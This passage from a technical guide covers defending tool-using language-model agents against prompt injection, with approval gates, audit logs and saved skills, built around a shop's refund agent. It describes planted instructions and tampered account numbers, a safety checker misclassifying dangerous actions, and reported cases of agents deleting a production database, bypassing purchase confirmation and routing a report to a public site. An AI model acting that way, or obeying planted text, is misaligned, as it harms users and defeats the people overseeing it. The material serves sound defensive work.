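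FIDES, an earlier system by some of the same researchers as Kolluri and colleagues, avoids the estimate by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, but reading them makes the model's context untrusted. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that confining sensitive tool calls to particular agents can also reduce how much useful work labels block.

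Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking a person to approve anything. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, the agent finished 35.5% of tasks using simple labels and 50.1% using FIDES. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1% by telling the model about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. An agent that had no labels and needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%.

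They use this comparison to make a fair objection to how most studies measure the drawbacks of protection. Those studies compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that may do anything, although few companies would let the unprotected agent make payments unsupervised. Labels save work compared with having the agent ask for permission each time.

### Fixing the order before the agent reads anything

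CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. According to Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, it uses two models. One receives only the user's request and turns it into a program. The other reads emails, web pages and other tool results and can extract details such as a date or a name, but it can't change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and software checks this record before each tool call.

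CaMeL let through only 0.2% of attacks in the comparison by Hempel and colleagues, and none of 629 in a separate test in *SecureClaw* (2026). However, it completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks in the first test and 29 of 97 (29.9%) in the second. Hempel and colleagues measured a 45-point drop in task completion, while Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30% in earlier evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES, so the loss seems to depend considerably on the model and the setup. The newer tests also had nobody available to approve blocked actions, which lowers task completion for strict systems.

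*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. CaMeL's program can't depend on instructions that the agent finds during a task, even when the user wants the agent to follow them.

Fixing the order of actions also doesn't protect the values that pass through them. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice on which somebody has changed the account number. An agent that reads the invoice and then pays it follows the user's plan exactly but sends the money to the wrong account. Their system, SPA, therefore writes the whole plan, then checks the labels of every value in it before running any tool.

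In their tests, a small GPT-5.4 model using only a fixed plan completed 53.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding the label check stopped those four but lowered completion to 29.0%, mostly because the check rejected plans that used outside data in a sensitive action. That is a large loss of usefulness for stopping four attacks. However, the attacks mainly planted instructions, which a fixed plan already guards against, so the test is weak evidence of how often labels would catch a false account number.

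#### Later systems that let the plan change

Kairos runs the agent inside an isolated virtual machine and controls what leaves it. Written rules approve an action immediately if its important values, such as the recipient, come from trusted sources. When the rules can't decide, Kairos holds the action and, where possible, lets the agent continue as if it had gone through. A separate language model judges the action after seeing what followed.

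When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every doubtful action instead of consulting its judging model, about as many attacks succeeded, but Kairos completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 85.1% with the model. The judging model therefore accounts for about half of the completed tasks, but it reads untrusted text and can be misled. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, the attacker kept rewriting the planted text in response to the defence, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. On AgentDyn, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but task completion under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%.

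ATrust uses a small trained model to select the parts of each tool result that the task needs. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, it reduced the rate of successful attacks from 37.8% to 4.4% without the large loss of completed tasks seen with stricter defences. The filter could still let through false information that is relevant to the task, such as a false account number on an invoice the agent has to pay, so I don't think it can replace a check on where the number came from.

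### Data that the model never sees

Programmatic tool calling can also keep data from the model. Anthropic describes a program that copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce without showing them to the model. The harness can also replace names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, then restore the real values when the program calls the next tool.

Because ordinary software handles the transfer, a developer can write fixed rules about where data may go. For example, the shop could allow addresses from its order records to go only to the courier's booking tool. It needs this rule because a model that can't see an address can still write a program that sends it to the wrong place. Anthropic gives figures for the tokens saved by keeping data from the model, but none for security. This approach also doesn't help when the model has to read the data, as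 it does to work out which item Dana means.

A compiler can enforce some of these rules before the program starts. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a bibliography whose entries must all come from one database. The tool that writes the file accepts only a special type of value that only the database lookup can produce, just as a refund tool can require proof of an identity check. The agent can still read a result and write a new program in response. Zhou and colleagues report that it completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

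LACUNA, the Scala system that checks a model's code before running it, can restrict permissions in a similar way. Generated code can use only the tools and data that the surrounding program makes available. Zhao and colleagues aim only to limit what the code can reach, not to prevent planted text from influencing the model.

### Rules tested on recorded attacks

Developers can test rules on recorded runs without running an agent. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues did this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), using runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. They wrote five general rules in temporal logic, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

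| Recorded runs | Runs that a rule flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Ordinary AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The 136 STAC attacks that the rules missed ended in actions outside the five types, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar. False alarms are a more serious problem. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because banking agents routinely pay people.

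The AgentDojo runs contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of the five types. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results. The 70% figures therefore don't show that temporal logic is good at detecting attacks.

Another rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier transactions. Compared with the general payment rule, it reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary banking runs, though false alarms also fell when the researchers pooled 700 runs from many models.

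The history also needs protection from planted text. The first version of this rule trusted any text formatted like an account record, and a single planted line made it accept 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. The repaired version trusts a recipient only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had requested. None of the planted lines worked against it, and it detected as many of the original attacks as the first version did.

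Replaying old runs can't show what an agent would do after a rule blocked an action. It might find a safe alternative, give up, or try another harmful route. A flagged ordinary run might still have completed its task with the rule in force, but nobody reran it to check. A rule fired before the final harmful action in 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but legitimate steps in the user's own task may have triggered some of those early firings.

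The recordings also lack timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "the approval must be less than a day old". Better record-keeping wouldn't supply the missing approvals, because the user in each AgentDojo run sends only one message, at the start, and so can't approve anything later. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer stays in the conversation, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

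## Human approval, interruption and audit

Requiring approval before a payment is useful only if someone is available to give it. The shop also has to decide what that person will approve, because they see different information under each option.

| What the person approves | What they see | What they can stop | What they can fairly be blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | one request and its arguments, just before it runs | that request | passing a request that was visibly wrong |
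| The plan | the steps, but not the values that later lookups will return | a missing or unwanted step, before anything runs | the choice of steps |
| The program | every step, branch and calculation | a fault in the code, before anything runs | faults that a competent reader of code would notice |
| A class of actions, such as refunds up to €200 | a rule, but no individual case | future cases, by changing the rule | the limit they set |

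Approving each action separately can keep a reviewer from seeing the whole sequence, even though it sounds like the strictest method. In Dana's faulty run, the reviewer would see a request to refund €65 on order 7719. The request looks normal because the order does total €65, and nothing on the screen shows that the identity check is missing. Somebody reading the plan would notice that the check isn't there.

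The approval screen for a refund should show Dana's message, the order lines with their prices and the result of the identity check, all taken from the shop's records rather than the agent's summary. Without this information, the reviewer can do little to check the refund but can still be blamed for it.

An approval should also cover only the exact request that the reviewer saw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the company's coding agent that replaces most human approvals with a language model that checks risky actions. When this check let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had already approved. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

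### Placing the gates in the refund agent

Auto mode sorts actions by how much damage they could do. It needs no approval to read, search or edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review edits through version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the check. The shop can sort its own actions by whether it can undo them and what a mistake would cost.

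| Action | Can the shop undo it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups and the identity check | nothing to undo | the agent, within the records its tools allow |
| Store credit | until the customer spends it | the agent |
| Standard confirmation email | no | ordinary code with a fixed text |
| Card refund up to the limit | no | the fixed workflow, with a sample checked later |
| Card refund above the limit | no | a person, before the payment |

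To set the limit, the shop needs the cost of one review (c), the share of refunds that are wrong (p) and the share of wrong refunds that a reviewer catches (d). If a wrong refund loses its whole amount, a review pays for itself when the refund is larger than

> c / (p × d)

Suppose a two-minute review costs €1 in wages, 1% of refunds are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. The limit above which review saves more than it costs is then €1 / (0.01 × 0.5), or €200. It should be lower if fraud makes large refunds more likely to be wrong.

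The limit for refunds without human approval has to apply to the total refunded on an order. Otherwise an agent that needs approval to refund €300 could refund €150 twice without it. A graph check like Agentproof's can confirm that every path to a large payment goes through the approval step.

### The reviewer's load

If the agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and needs approval for all five actions in each, reviewers face 5,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, that is about 42 hours of work, enough for more than five full-time staff. Three of the five requests for each complaint are for lookups or the identity check, which change nothing. If ten refunds a day are wrong, only one request in 500 contains a mistake.

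Now suppose the shop requires approval only for refunds above €200, and one run in 20 includes one. That leaves 50 requests a day, which take an hour and 40 minutes to review even at two minutes each. The other 950 runs go ahead without review, so some incorrect small refunds will go through.

Approvals also delay the customer. If each request waits ten minutes in a queue, five requests add 50 minutes to a job that might otherwise take one minute. The order may change during the wait, so the refund tool has to check its conditions again after the approval.

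### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code in early 2026, when the default was to ask for approval of every action. The Decoder reports that new users turned off these requests completely in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share passed 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

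Experienced users may be giving up step-by-step approval and watching for problems instead. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study reposted by The Greek Courier, suggests that some of the shift in oversight comes from users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

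Monitoring works only if there is time to react. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest lasted more than 45 minutes. A person can follow a 45-minute coding job, but not 1,000 refunds a day, or about two a minute during working hours. A shop with that volume has to hold risky payments until someone has reviewed them.

#### An experiment on approving dangerous commands

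Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

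Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue makes reviewers less reliable, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh. Approval requests therefore have to make the danger easy to see, as well as being less frequent.

The testers had less at stake than people working on their own code, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless real users are. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product. If the shop's reviewers caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds, the break-even limit would rise from €200 to about €735. The shop can measure how many its reviewers actually catch by adding fake refunds with obvious mistakes to the queue and blocking their payment.

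Users rejected 39% of plans, a far higher rate than for single actions. They may have read plans more carefully, or they may have rejected safe plans because they wanted a different approach. The experiment didn't include plans, so it doesn't show how well people spot a dangerous step in one.

#### The case against constant approval

These results support the objection that constant approval adds delay and little safety. Anthropic reports that business-plan users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode.

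In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The evidence is therefore a good reason not to require human approval for every lookup, but it is not a reason to skip approval for a €900 refund. The shop can check actions like lookups automatically and save its reviewers' attention for actions like large refunds.

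### Instructions that no mechanism enforces

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case because the agent had instructions not to do this. An instruction is text in the model's context, so it makes a forbidden action less likely, but the agent can still carry it out if its permissions allow. If the agent had been unable to delete live data, or if the harness had held every deletion for approval, the model's decision would have produced an error message instead.

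A confirmation step can fail in the same way if the model decides when to ask. Rabanser and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bypassed the user's confirmation when it made a purchase.

Pan and colleagues recommend writing an operating procedure for an agent, much as a company would for a junior employee. The procedure lists the permitted tools and targets, the prohibited actions, the conditions for stopping or asking for help, and the actions that need human confirmation. Developers then have to turn this document into permissions and checks that the agent can't waive.

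Microsoft is also trying to change how its models behave, and in September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for them. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Bishop (2026) adds in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Microsoft hasn't yet trained any models on the code. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version from 2027.

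Many benchmarks give an agent no credit if it stops and asks for help, which conflicts with the rule about failing a task. Pan and colleagues argue that a system behaves reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person. The shop should count refunds correctly passed to staff separately from failed ones.

It can be hard to tell a workaround from a legitimate alternative. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, but trying another internal drive might have been fine.

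Training can make a model more likely to stop at such a point but can't guarantee it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, makes a similar argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He writes that companies can't trace a model's behavior to particular training data or weights, and that a provider's assurances don't relieve them of responsibility. He wants companies to treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, and to keep the controls on its access and actions outside the model.

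### Stopping a run halfway

Nadella also calls for an "emergency brake" that always lets an authorized person pause or shut down a model mid-task. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reported the proposal in The Next Web in October.

A stop mechanism is easy to build. The harness checks for a stop signal before each action and runs nothing more once it finds one, whatever the model outputs. If the model has written a program, the harness can block the program's next tool call.

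Dealing with the work that the run leaves behind is harder. Nadella's essay doesn't discuss this problem, but Dana's refund shows how much it matters when the run is stopped.

| When somebody stops the run | What is unfinished | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| After the order lookup | nothing has changed | stop at once |
| While the refund request is waiting for a reply | nobody knows whether Dana has been paid | check the payment until the outcome is certain, then stop |
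| After the payment, before the order record changes | the record doesn't show the refund | finish the record with the same request key, then stop |
| After the refund, before the email | Dana doesn't know about the money | stop, and give the email to staff |

A safe stopping point has to meet four conditions:

- every action that has started has a known outcome;
- the shop's records match what happened elsewhere, such as at the payment company;
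- a saved list shows which steps are complete and which remain, with their request keys;
- somebody, or some other software, is responsible for anything the agent has reserved or promised.

If the run is between two such points, ordinary code should take it to the next one or run compensating actions to return it to the previous one. The model should have no part in this, since the person may have stopped the run because an attacker had misled the model. In an emergency, the shop may also want to cancel the agent's permissions immediately. The recovery code therefore needs its own permissions, or it won't be able to correct the order record.

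Software can also stop an agent. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process instead. The shop would need to add a step that sends the case and the saved list to staff, or Dana might never hear back.

### What an audit log holds

After a stopped run or a complaint, somebody has to find out what happened. The log that makes replay possible already contains the requests and results. For an audit, the shop also needs to know who had the authority to act and why the software let each action through. The entry for Dana's refund might look like this:

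| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and customer | complaint 3302, customer C118 |
| Versions | the model, instructions, tools and rules in use |
| Request | `issue_refund`, order 7719, line 1, €40, with its request key |
| Evidence | identity matched at 14:02; kettle listed at €40 |
| Decision | all rules passed; below the limit, so no reviewer |
| Result | refund number and status from the payment company |

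For a larger refund, the log entry would include the reviewer's name, the time, and exactly what the screen showed, so the shop can later check whether the reviewer or the screen was at fault. The entry records that the PIN matched but shouldn't contain the PIN itself.

If the agent keeps information between runs, Pan and colleagues recommend recording where each stored item came from and what authority it carries. Otherwise the agent could mistake an old "refund approved" note for permission to make a new payment.

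Nadella wants the evidence to be tamper-proof and readable by people, and wants companies to be able to reconstruct an outcome without relying on the model's account. The harness should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. A common way to reveal later changes is to store a hash with each entry, a short code computed from the entry and the previous hash:

> hashᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hashᵢ₋₁)

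Changing €65 to €40 in an old entry would then break the match with every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so the shop should regularly save the latest hash outside the log.

The log should also keep the model's visible reasoning because, as Anthropic notes, a model's actions can look harmless while its reasoning reveals a harmful intention. Auto mode's check deliberately ignores what the agent writes about its own actions, so that the agent's explanations can't influence approval. That is sensible when approving actions in real time, but an investigator needs the reasoning too. The reasoning is a useful clue but weak proof because, as Nadella points out, nobody yet knows how to make models' accounts of their reasoning consistently faithful.

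A log is useful only if somebody reads it. Suppose staff check 50 random refunds below the limit each day, and 1% of all such refunds are wrong. Each day's sample has a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a week's samples have a 97% chance. Checking 50 small refunds takes about as long as approving 50 large ones, and no customer has to wait. The checks won't get the money back, but staff who recognise the mistakes will learn within days that the agent is making them, and can lower the limit or stop the agent while they look for the cause.

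## Saving a composed procedure as a new action

The shop's logs soon contain many runs like Dana's, in which the agent makes the same five calls in the same order. The agent can save this sequence as a composite action, a procedure made of several actions that it can call as one. In later runs, it makes one request instead of five and has fewer chances to skip a step. But a mistake in the saved procedure affects every run that uses it.

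### Turning traces into a function

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect After Failure*, built HiMeco, an agent that explores simulated rooms to answer questions about them and turns recurring parts of its own programs into new actions. A pattern qualifies if it appears in at least m episodes and a large enough share of those episodes succeeded:

> successful episodes with the pattern / all episodes with the pattern ≥ θ

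The shop also has to count failed runs, because a sequence that appears in 38 successes may also appear in 40 failures. HiMeco counts an episode as a success only if the answer was right and the agent gathered the required evidence. By that standard, a run that refunds the right €40 without an identity check is not a good basis for a saved function.

HiMeco then replaces the specifics with parameters and keeps the branches and checks. For Dana's trace, the replacements would be:

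| In Dana's trace | In the function |
|---|---|
| her email address, her PIN, order 7719 | parameters |
| line 1, the kettle | a parameter, because the model has to choose the item |
| customer number C118 | the result of `find_customer` |
| €40 | the price that `get_order` returns for the chosen line |
| "We have refunded €40" | a fixed sentence with the price filled in |

It would be a mistake to make the amount a parameter, because the model could then get it wrong again.

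A successful trace has no branches for a wrong PIN or a failed payment, because neither happened. HiMeco can copy branches from the programs its agent wrote, but the shop's agent made separate calls, so the missing branches have to come from the tools' contracts. The result might look like this:

```
def refund_one_item(email, pin, order_number, line):
    customer = find_customer(email)
    if verify_identity(customer, pin) != "match":
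        return "IDENTITY_NOT_VERIFIED"
    order = get_order(order_number)
    prices = {item.line: item.price_cents for item in order.items}
    if line not in prices:
        return "NO_SUCH_LINE"
    refund = issue_refund(order_number, [line], prices[line])
    if refund.status != "paid":
        return refund              # includes OUTCOME_UNKNOWN
    text = f"We have refunded €{prices[line] / 100:.2f}."
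    if send_email(customer, text) != "sent":
        return "PAID_NOT_EMAILED"
    return refund
```

The agent still reads the order beforehand to work out which line Dana means. Inside the function, `issue_refund` still checks that the person who passed the identity check owns the order.

| Part | Contract for `refund_one_item` |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Refunds one damaged item at its full price and tells the customer. Not for partial refunds. |
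| From the harness | The request key, which goes to `issue_refund`. |
| Before | The PIN matches the order's owner. The order is not archived, and nobody has refunded the item. |
| After | The card has received one payment of the item's price, the order record shows it, and a confirmation email has gone out. |
| Errors: nothing paid | `IDENTITY_NOT_VERIFIED`, `NO_SUCH_LINE`, `AMOUNT_TOO_HIGH`, `ORDER_ARCHIVED` |
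| Errors: money may have moved | `PAID_NOT_RECORDED`, `OUTCOME_UNKNOWN`, `PAID_NOT_EMAILED` |
| Repeating | For 24 hours, the same key prevents a second payment, but not a second email. |
| Undoing | Not reversible. |

The last two rows show that a composite action is only as safe to repeat or undo as its least safe part. After testing the function, the harness stores it with a description so the model can find it like any other tool.

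### From Minecraft to websites

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, stored its procedures as JavaScript programs and retrieved them by description. It saved a program only after GPT-4 had judged from the state of the game that the task had succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, reports that removing this judge cut the number of items Voyager discovered by 73%. A different agent could use Voyager's library to solve tasks that it couldn't solve otherwise.

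*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) describes two projects from 2025 that applied the idea to websites. Agent Skill Induction writes Python functions from successful runs while the agent works through its tasks. SkillWeaver builds its functions by exploring a website before the first task.

### Saved code and written instructions

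Many saved procedures are text rather than code. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing an instruction file and sometimes scripts or reference documents. The agent first loads only the skill's name and description, then reads the rest when it decides to use the skill.

Once the model calls `refund_one_item`, the steps run in the saved order, whereas a written skill can't enforce an order. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often ignore written skills. The paper's system, HASP, uses short programs that inspect each action the model proposes and can replace it or add a correction to the context. On questions that required web searches, a small, older model averaged 20.5% with written skills in its prompt and 51.0% with these programs. Stronger models probably follow written skills more reliably, so the gap should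 be narrower for them.

Saved code also constrains an agent only if the agent has no other way to do the job. If `issue_refund` stays in its list of tools, the agent can call it directly and forget to send the email. The shop can remove that tool from the list, but staff then have to handle partial refunds.

Letting an agent depart from its instructions can be useful. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam-scheduling task whose skills recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the task in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three runs with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills, once by switching to a simpler method after its solver had stopped.

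*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among models that wrote robot programs from a library of skills. Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 wrote 12% to 24% of their first programs as new code, and reached 64% to 77% success after two rounds of feedback. Four models that wrote only 4% to 7% new code reached 44% to 48%. This doesn't prove that departing from the skills caused the better results, since stronger models may both write more new code and succeed more often. Still, it is a reason to save fixed procedures such as refunds as code, and to use written instructions where the agent may have to improvise.

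### A plain agent with the same budget

An agent uses tokens to write, check and retrieve saved procedures, and most studies don't count them. Hajimiri and colleagues asked whether an agent would do better by spending those tokens on the task itself. They tested three methods that learn while the agent works through a series of tasks:

- Agent Workflow Memory writes workflows in plain language;
- Agent Skill Induction saves Python functions;
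- ReasoningBank writes short lessons from successes and failures.

Agents with these methods could take up to ten steps per task. A plain agent that saved nothing could take up to 15, a limit that usually kept its total token use at or below theirs. A simple rule also removed duplicate text from the web pages the plain agent read. The researchers ran each method three times with each of three models on 655 WebArena tasks, which involve a shop, its administration panel, a forum and a code-hosting site. With Qwen, they also used 33 types of office task from WorkArena.

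The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the thousands of tokens per task.

| Method | WebArena, Gemini 3 Flash | WebArena, GPT-5.4-mini | WebArena, Qwen 3.6-27B | WorkArena, Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 44.78% (74) | 32.67% (90) | 42.14% (96) | 55.56% (109) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.34% (99) | 27.02% (89) | 38.01% (115) | 53.53% (103) |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.02% (107) | 29.00% (100) | 40.15% (126) | 48.49% (114) |
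| ReasoningBank | 39.33% (83) | 24.58% (81) | 37.00% (102) | 55.56% (120) |

The plain agent had the best average on WebArena with every model and tied for the best on WorkArena. The budgets were only approximately equal, and with GPT-5.4-mini, two of the methods used fewer tokens than the plain agent.

The five extra steps don't fully explain the result. Hajimiri and colleagues also ran the plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash for only ten steps, without removing duplicate text. Weighted by the number of tasks on each site, its success rate was 41.4%, slightly above that of the best of the three methods, and it used about a third fewer tokens than that method. The saved material therefore seems to have added little even when every agent had the same number of steps. It also uses extra tokens, because the agent has to produce it and then reread it at every later step.

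Results also varied between runs. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent solved 46.5% of the shopping tasks at least once in three runs, but only 27.8% in all three. A single run could easily make the worse method look better.

Saved procedures could still help the shop despite these results. Each method started with an empty library and had to build it during the test, whereas the work of building a library beforehand is spread over many later uses. Hajimiri and colleagues also say that saved procedures may do better when tasks are similar, as complaints about damaged goods are.

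### Functions that entered the library after failing

Many of the functions that Agent Skill Induction saved didn't work. It tests a new function by having the agent attempt a task with that function as its first call. If the function fails, the agent can still finish the task with ordinary actions. A language model then judges the whole attempt, so a function that failed can still enter the library if the attempt succeeded.

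With GPT-5.4-mini on the shopping tasks, 72.2% of new functions failed immediately. The agent recovered by other means in 54.2% of those cases, so about 17 failed functions still passed the test in each run. With Gemini 3 Flash, only 33.3% failed immediately, but the agent recovered in 69.0% of those cases.

A common cause was that the functions referred to buttons and fields by numbers that change when a page reloads. This fault would be rarer in the shop because its tools have stable argument names. Another fault could easily occur there. One saved function filled in a refund request form but always gave the reason that the product had broken after three days, whatever the customer's complaint.

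The judge was also unreliable. It received the agent's final text and sometimes the last page, but not the earlier pages. On the shopping tasks, about half of the workflows that Agent Workflow Memory learned came from runs that had actually failed.

### Testing the function alone

A better admission test calls the function directly, so no agent can work around its errors. It uses new cases, because a value that should have been replaced with a parameter would still be correct for the trace that produced the function. It checks the shop's records against the function's contract instead of asking a model whether the result looks right.

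| Fresh case | What the test should find |
|---|---|
| A €12 bowl on line 3 of another customer's order | one payment of €12, one email |
| A wrong PIN | no payment, no email |
| The right PIN, but somebody else's order | no payment, no email |
| An archived order | no payment, and the error `ORDER_ARCHIVED` |
| A payment that runs although its reply gets lost | the error `OUTCOME_UNKNOWN`, and no email yet |
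| The same call twice with the same key | one payment in total |

The function doesn't call a model, so the shop can run each case once on a fixed copy of its data. Longer functions need more cases because every branch needs at least one.

A correct function can still make an agent worse if the model calls it at the wrong time. So the shop also has to run the whole agent with and without the function, on enough complaints to detect a difference. The average result can improve even when the function causes some new failures. In one robotics project that Li and colleagues describe, saved procedures fixed failures in 58 of 300 simulated episodes but caused failures in 32 that the agent had handled without them.

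Robotics researchers already use tests of this kind. Skill2Real accepts a change to its skills only if the change helps in 25 trials from starting positions that the agent didn't train on. Without this check, success on a set of long tasks fell from 56.3% to 43.0%. RoboBridge compares each new version of a skill with the current one on separate cases. Removing that comparison lowered success from 83% to 69% on one set of tasks and from 94% to 63% on another. ReSkill hid the records of the test layouts from the agents that wrote the code, because new versions kept improving on the eight development layouts without improving on others.

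The number of trials matters as well. In another experiment in the survey, an agent revised the software around a second agent and kept a revision only if it beat the current version on the same cases. With 100 trials per round, success on unseen cases rose from 51% to 67%. With five trials per round, the final version scored 47%, worse than the starting version.

HASP's admission test is weaker. After confirming that a new program runs without errors, HASP gives it a score from 0 to 1 and admits it if the score is at least 0.60, or at least 0.75 if the program addresses a new type of failure. Measured usefulness contributes at most 0.15 to that score, so a program could enter the library without improving any results.

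### Where saved procedures help

Cheng and colleagues reported more favorable results in October 2026. They tested 87 tasks that came with ready-made skills, using every combination of three models and three harnesses. The skills raised the success rate in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points. With GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, for example, it rose from 42.2% to 54.0%.

This doesn't contradict the results of Hajimiri and colleagues, because here the skills existed before the test and the agents didn't have to learn them. But Cheng and colleagues didn't measure cost or give the agents without skills a larger budget, so the gains may be smaller if both groups had equal budgets.

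On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some model-harness combinations and hurt others. With only three runs per task and condition, chance probably explains some of these reversals. But the exam-scheduling case shows that skills can do real harm, so the shop should test a skill with the model and harness that will use it.

Robots have gained more from saved procedures in some studies. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems with and without material from earlier work.

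| System | Evaluation tasks | Success without reuse | Success with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | the tasks used to build the library | 55% | 59% |
| AMP1+ | new layouts of practiced tasks | 26.4% | 84.1% |
| EmbodiedEvo | new tasks related to the practiced ones | 1.67% | 16.39% |
| Real2Worlds2Real | new long tasks | 44.1% | 69.1% |

The largest gain came on new versions of tasks the system had already practiced, and the shop would use `refund_one_item` for tasks of this kind. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of saved code, because some of the systems also stored notes.

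Removing HiMeco's library of executable skills lowered the agent's accuracy on three of four types of task, in one case from 85% to 65%. However, the agent had practiced on the test episodes, so this result doesn't show how well the skills work in new situations.

Performance can also depend on which model writes the library. In a robotics benchmark called SEAR, one model scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with a library it had written itself, and 60.6% with one written by another model. A shop that uses a cheap model to handle complaints could therefore have a stronger model write the saved functions.

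### Choosing and combining skills from a large library

Public collections now contain tens of thousands of skills, and the most relevant one isn't always the most useful. Cheng and colleagues had a model rank published skills for 23 tasks. In 16 of 69 comparisons, the top choice did worse than one ranked below it. In a task about cleaning up laboratory results, the top choice converted medical units but needed each value's unit as input, and working out those units was part of the task. A lower-ranked skill covered more of the necessary steps.

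Ranking the skills by how many of the required steps they supported raised the success rate of the top-ranked skill by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from 69 runs, so the gains are only three or four extra successes. The researchers also tested the method on the same tasks they used to develop it.

Some requests need several skills. TechTalks' *Beyond ReAct* describes Alibaba's SkillWeaver, which is unrelated to the 2025 web agent of the same name. It splits a request into steps, searches a library of 2,209 skills for each step, and uses the results to split the request again. This corrects steps that don't match the available skills, such as "download and parse the file" when downloading and parsing are separate skills. With a small model, the second attempt raised the share of requests split into the right number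 of steps from 51.0% to 67.7%. That figure doesn't show whether the steps were right or the plan would have worked.

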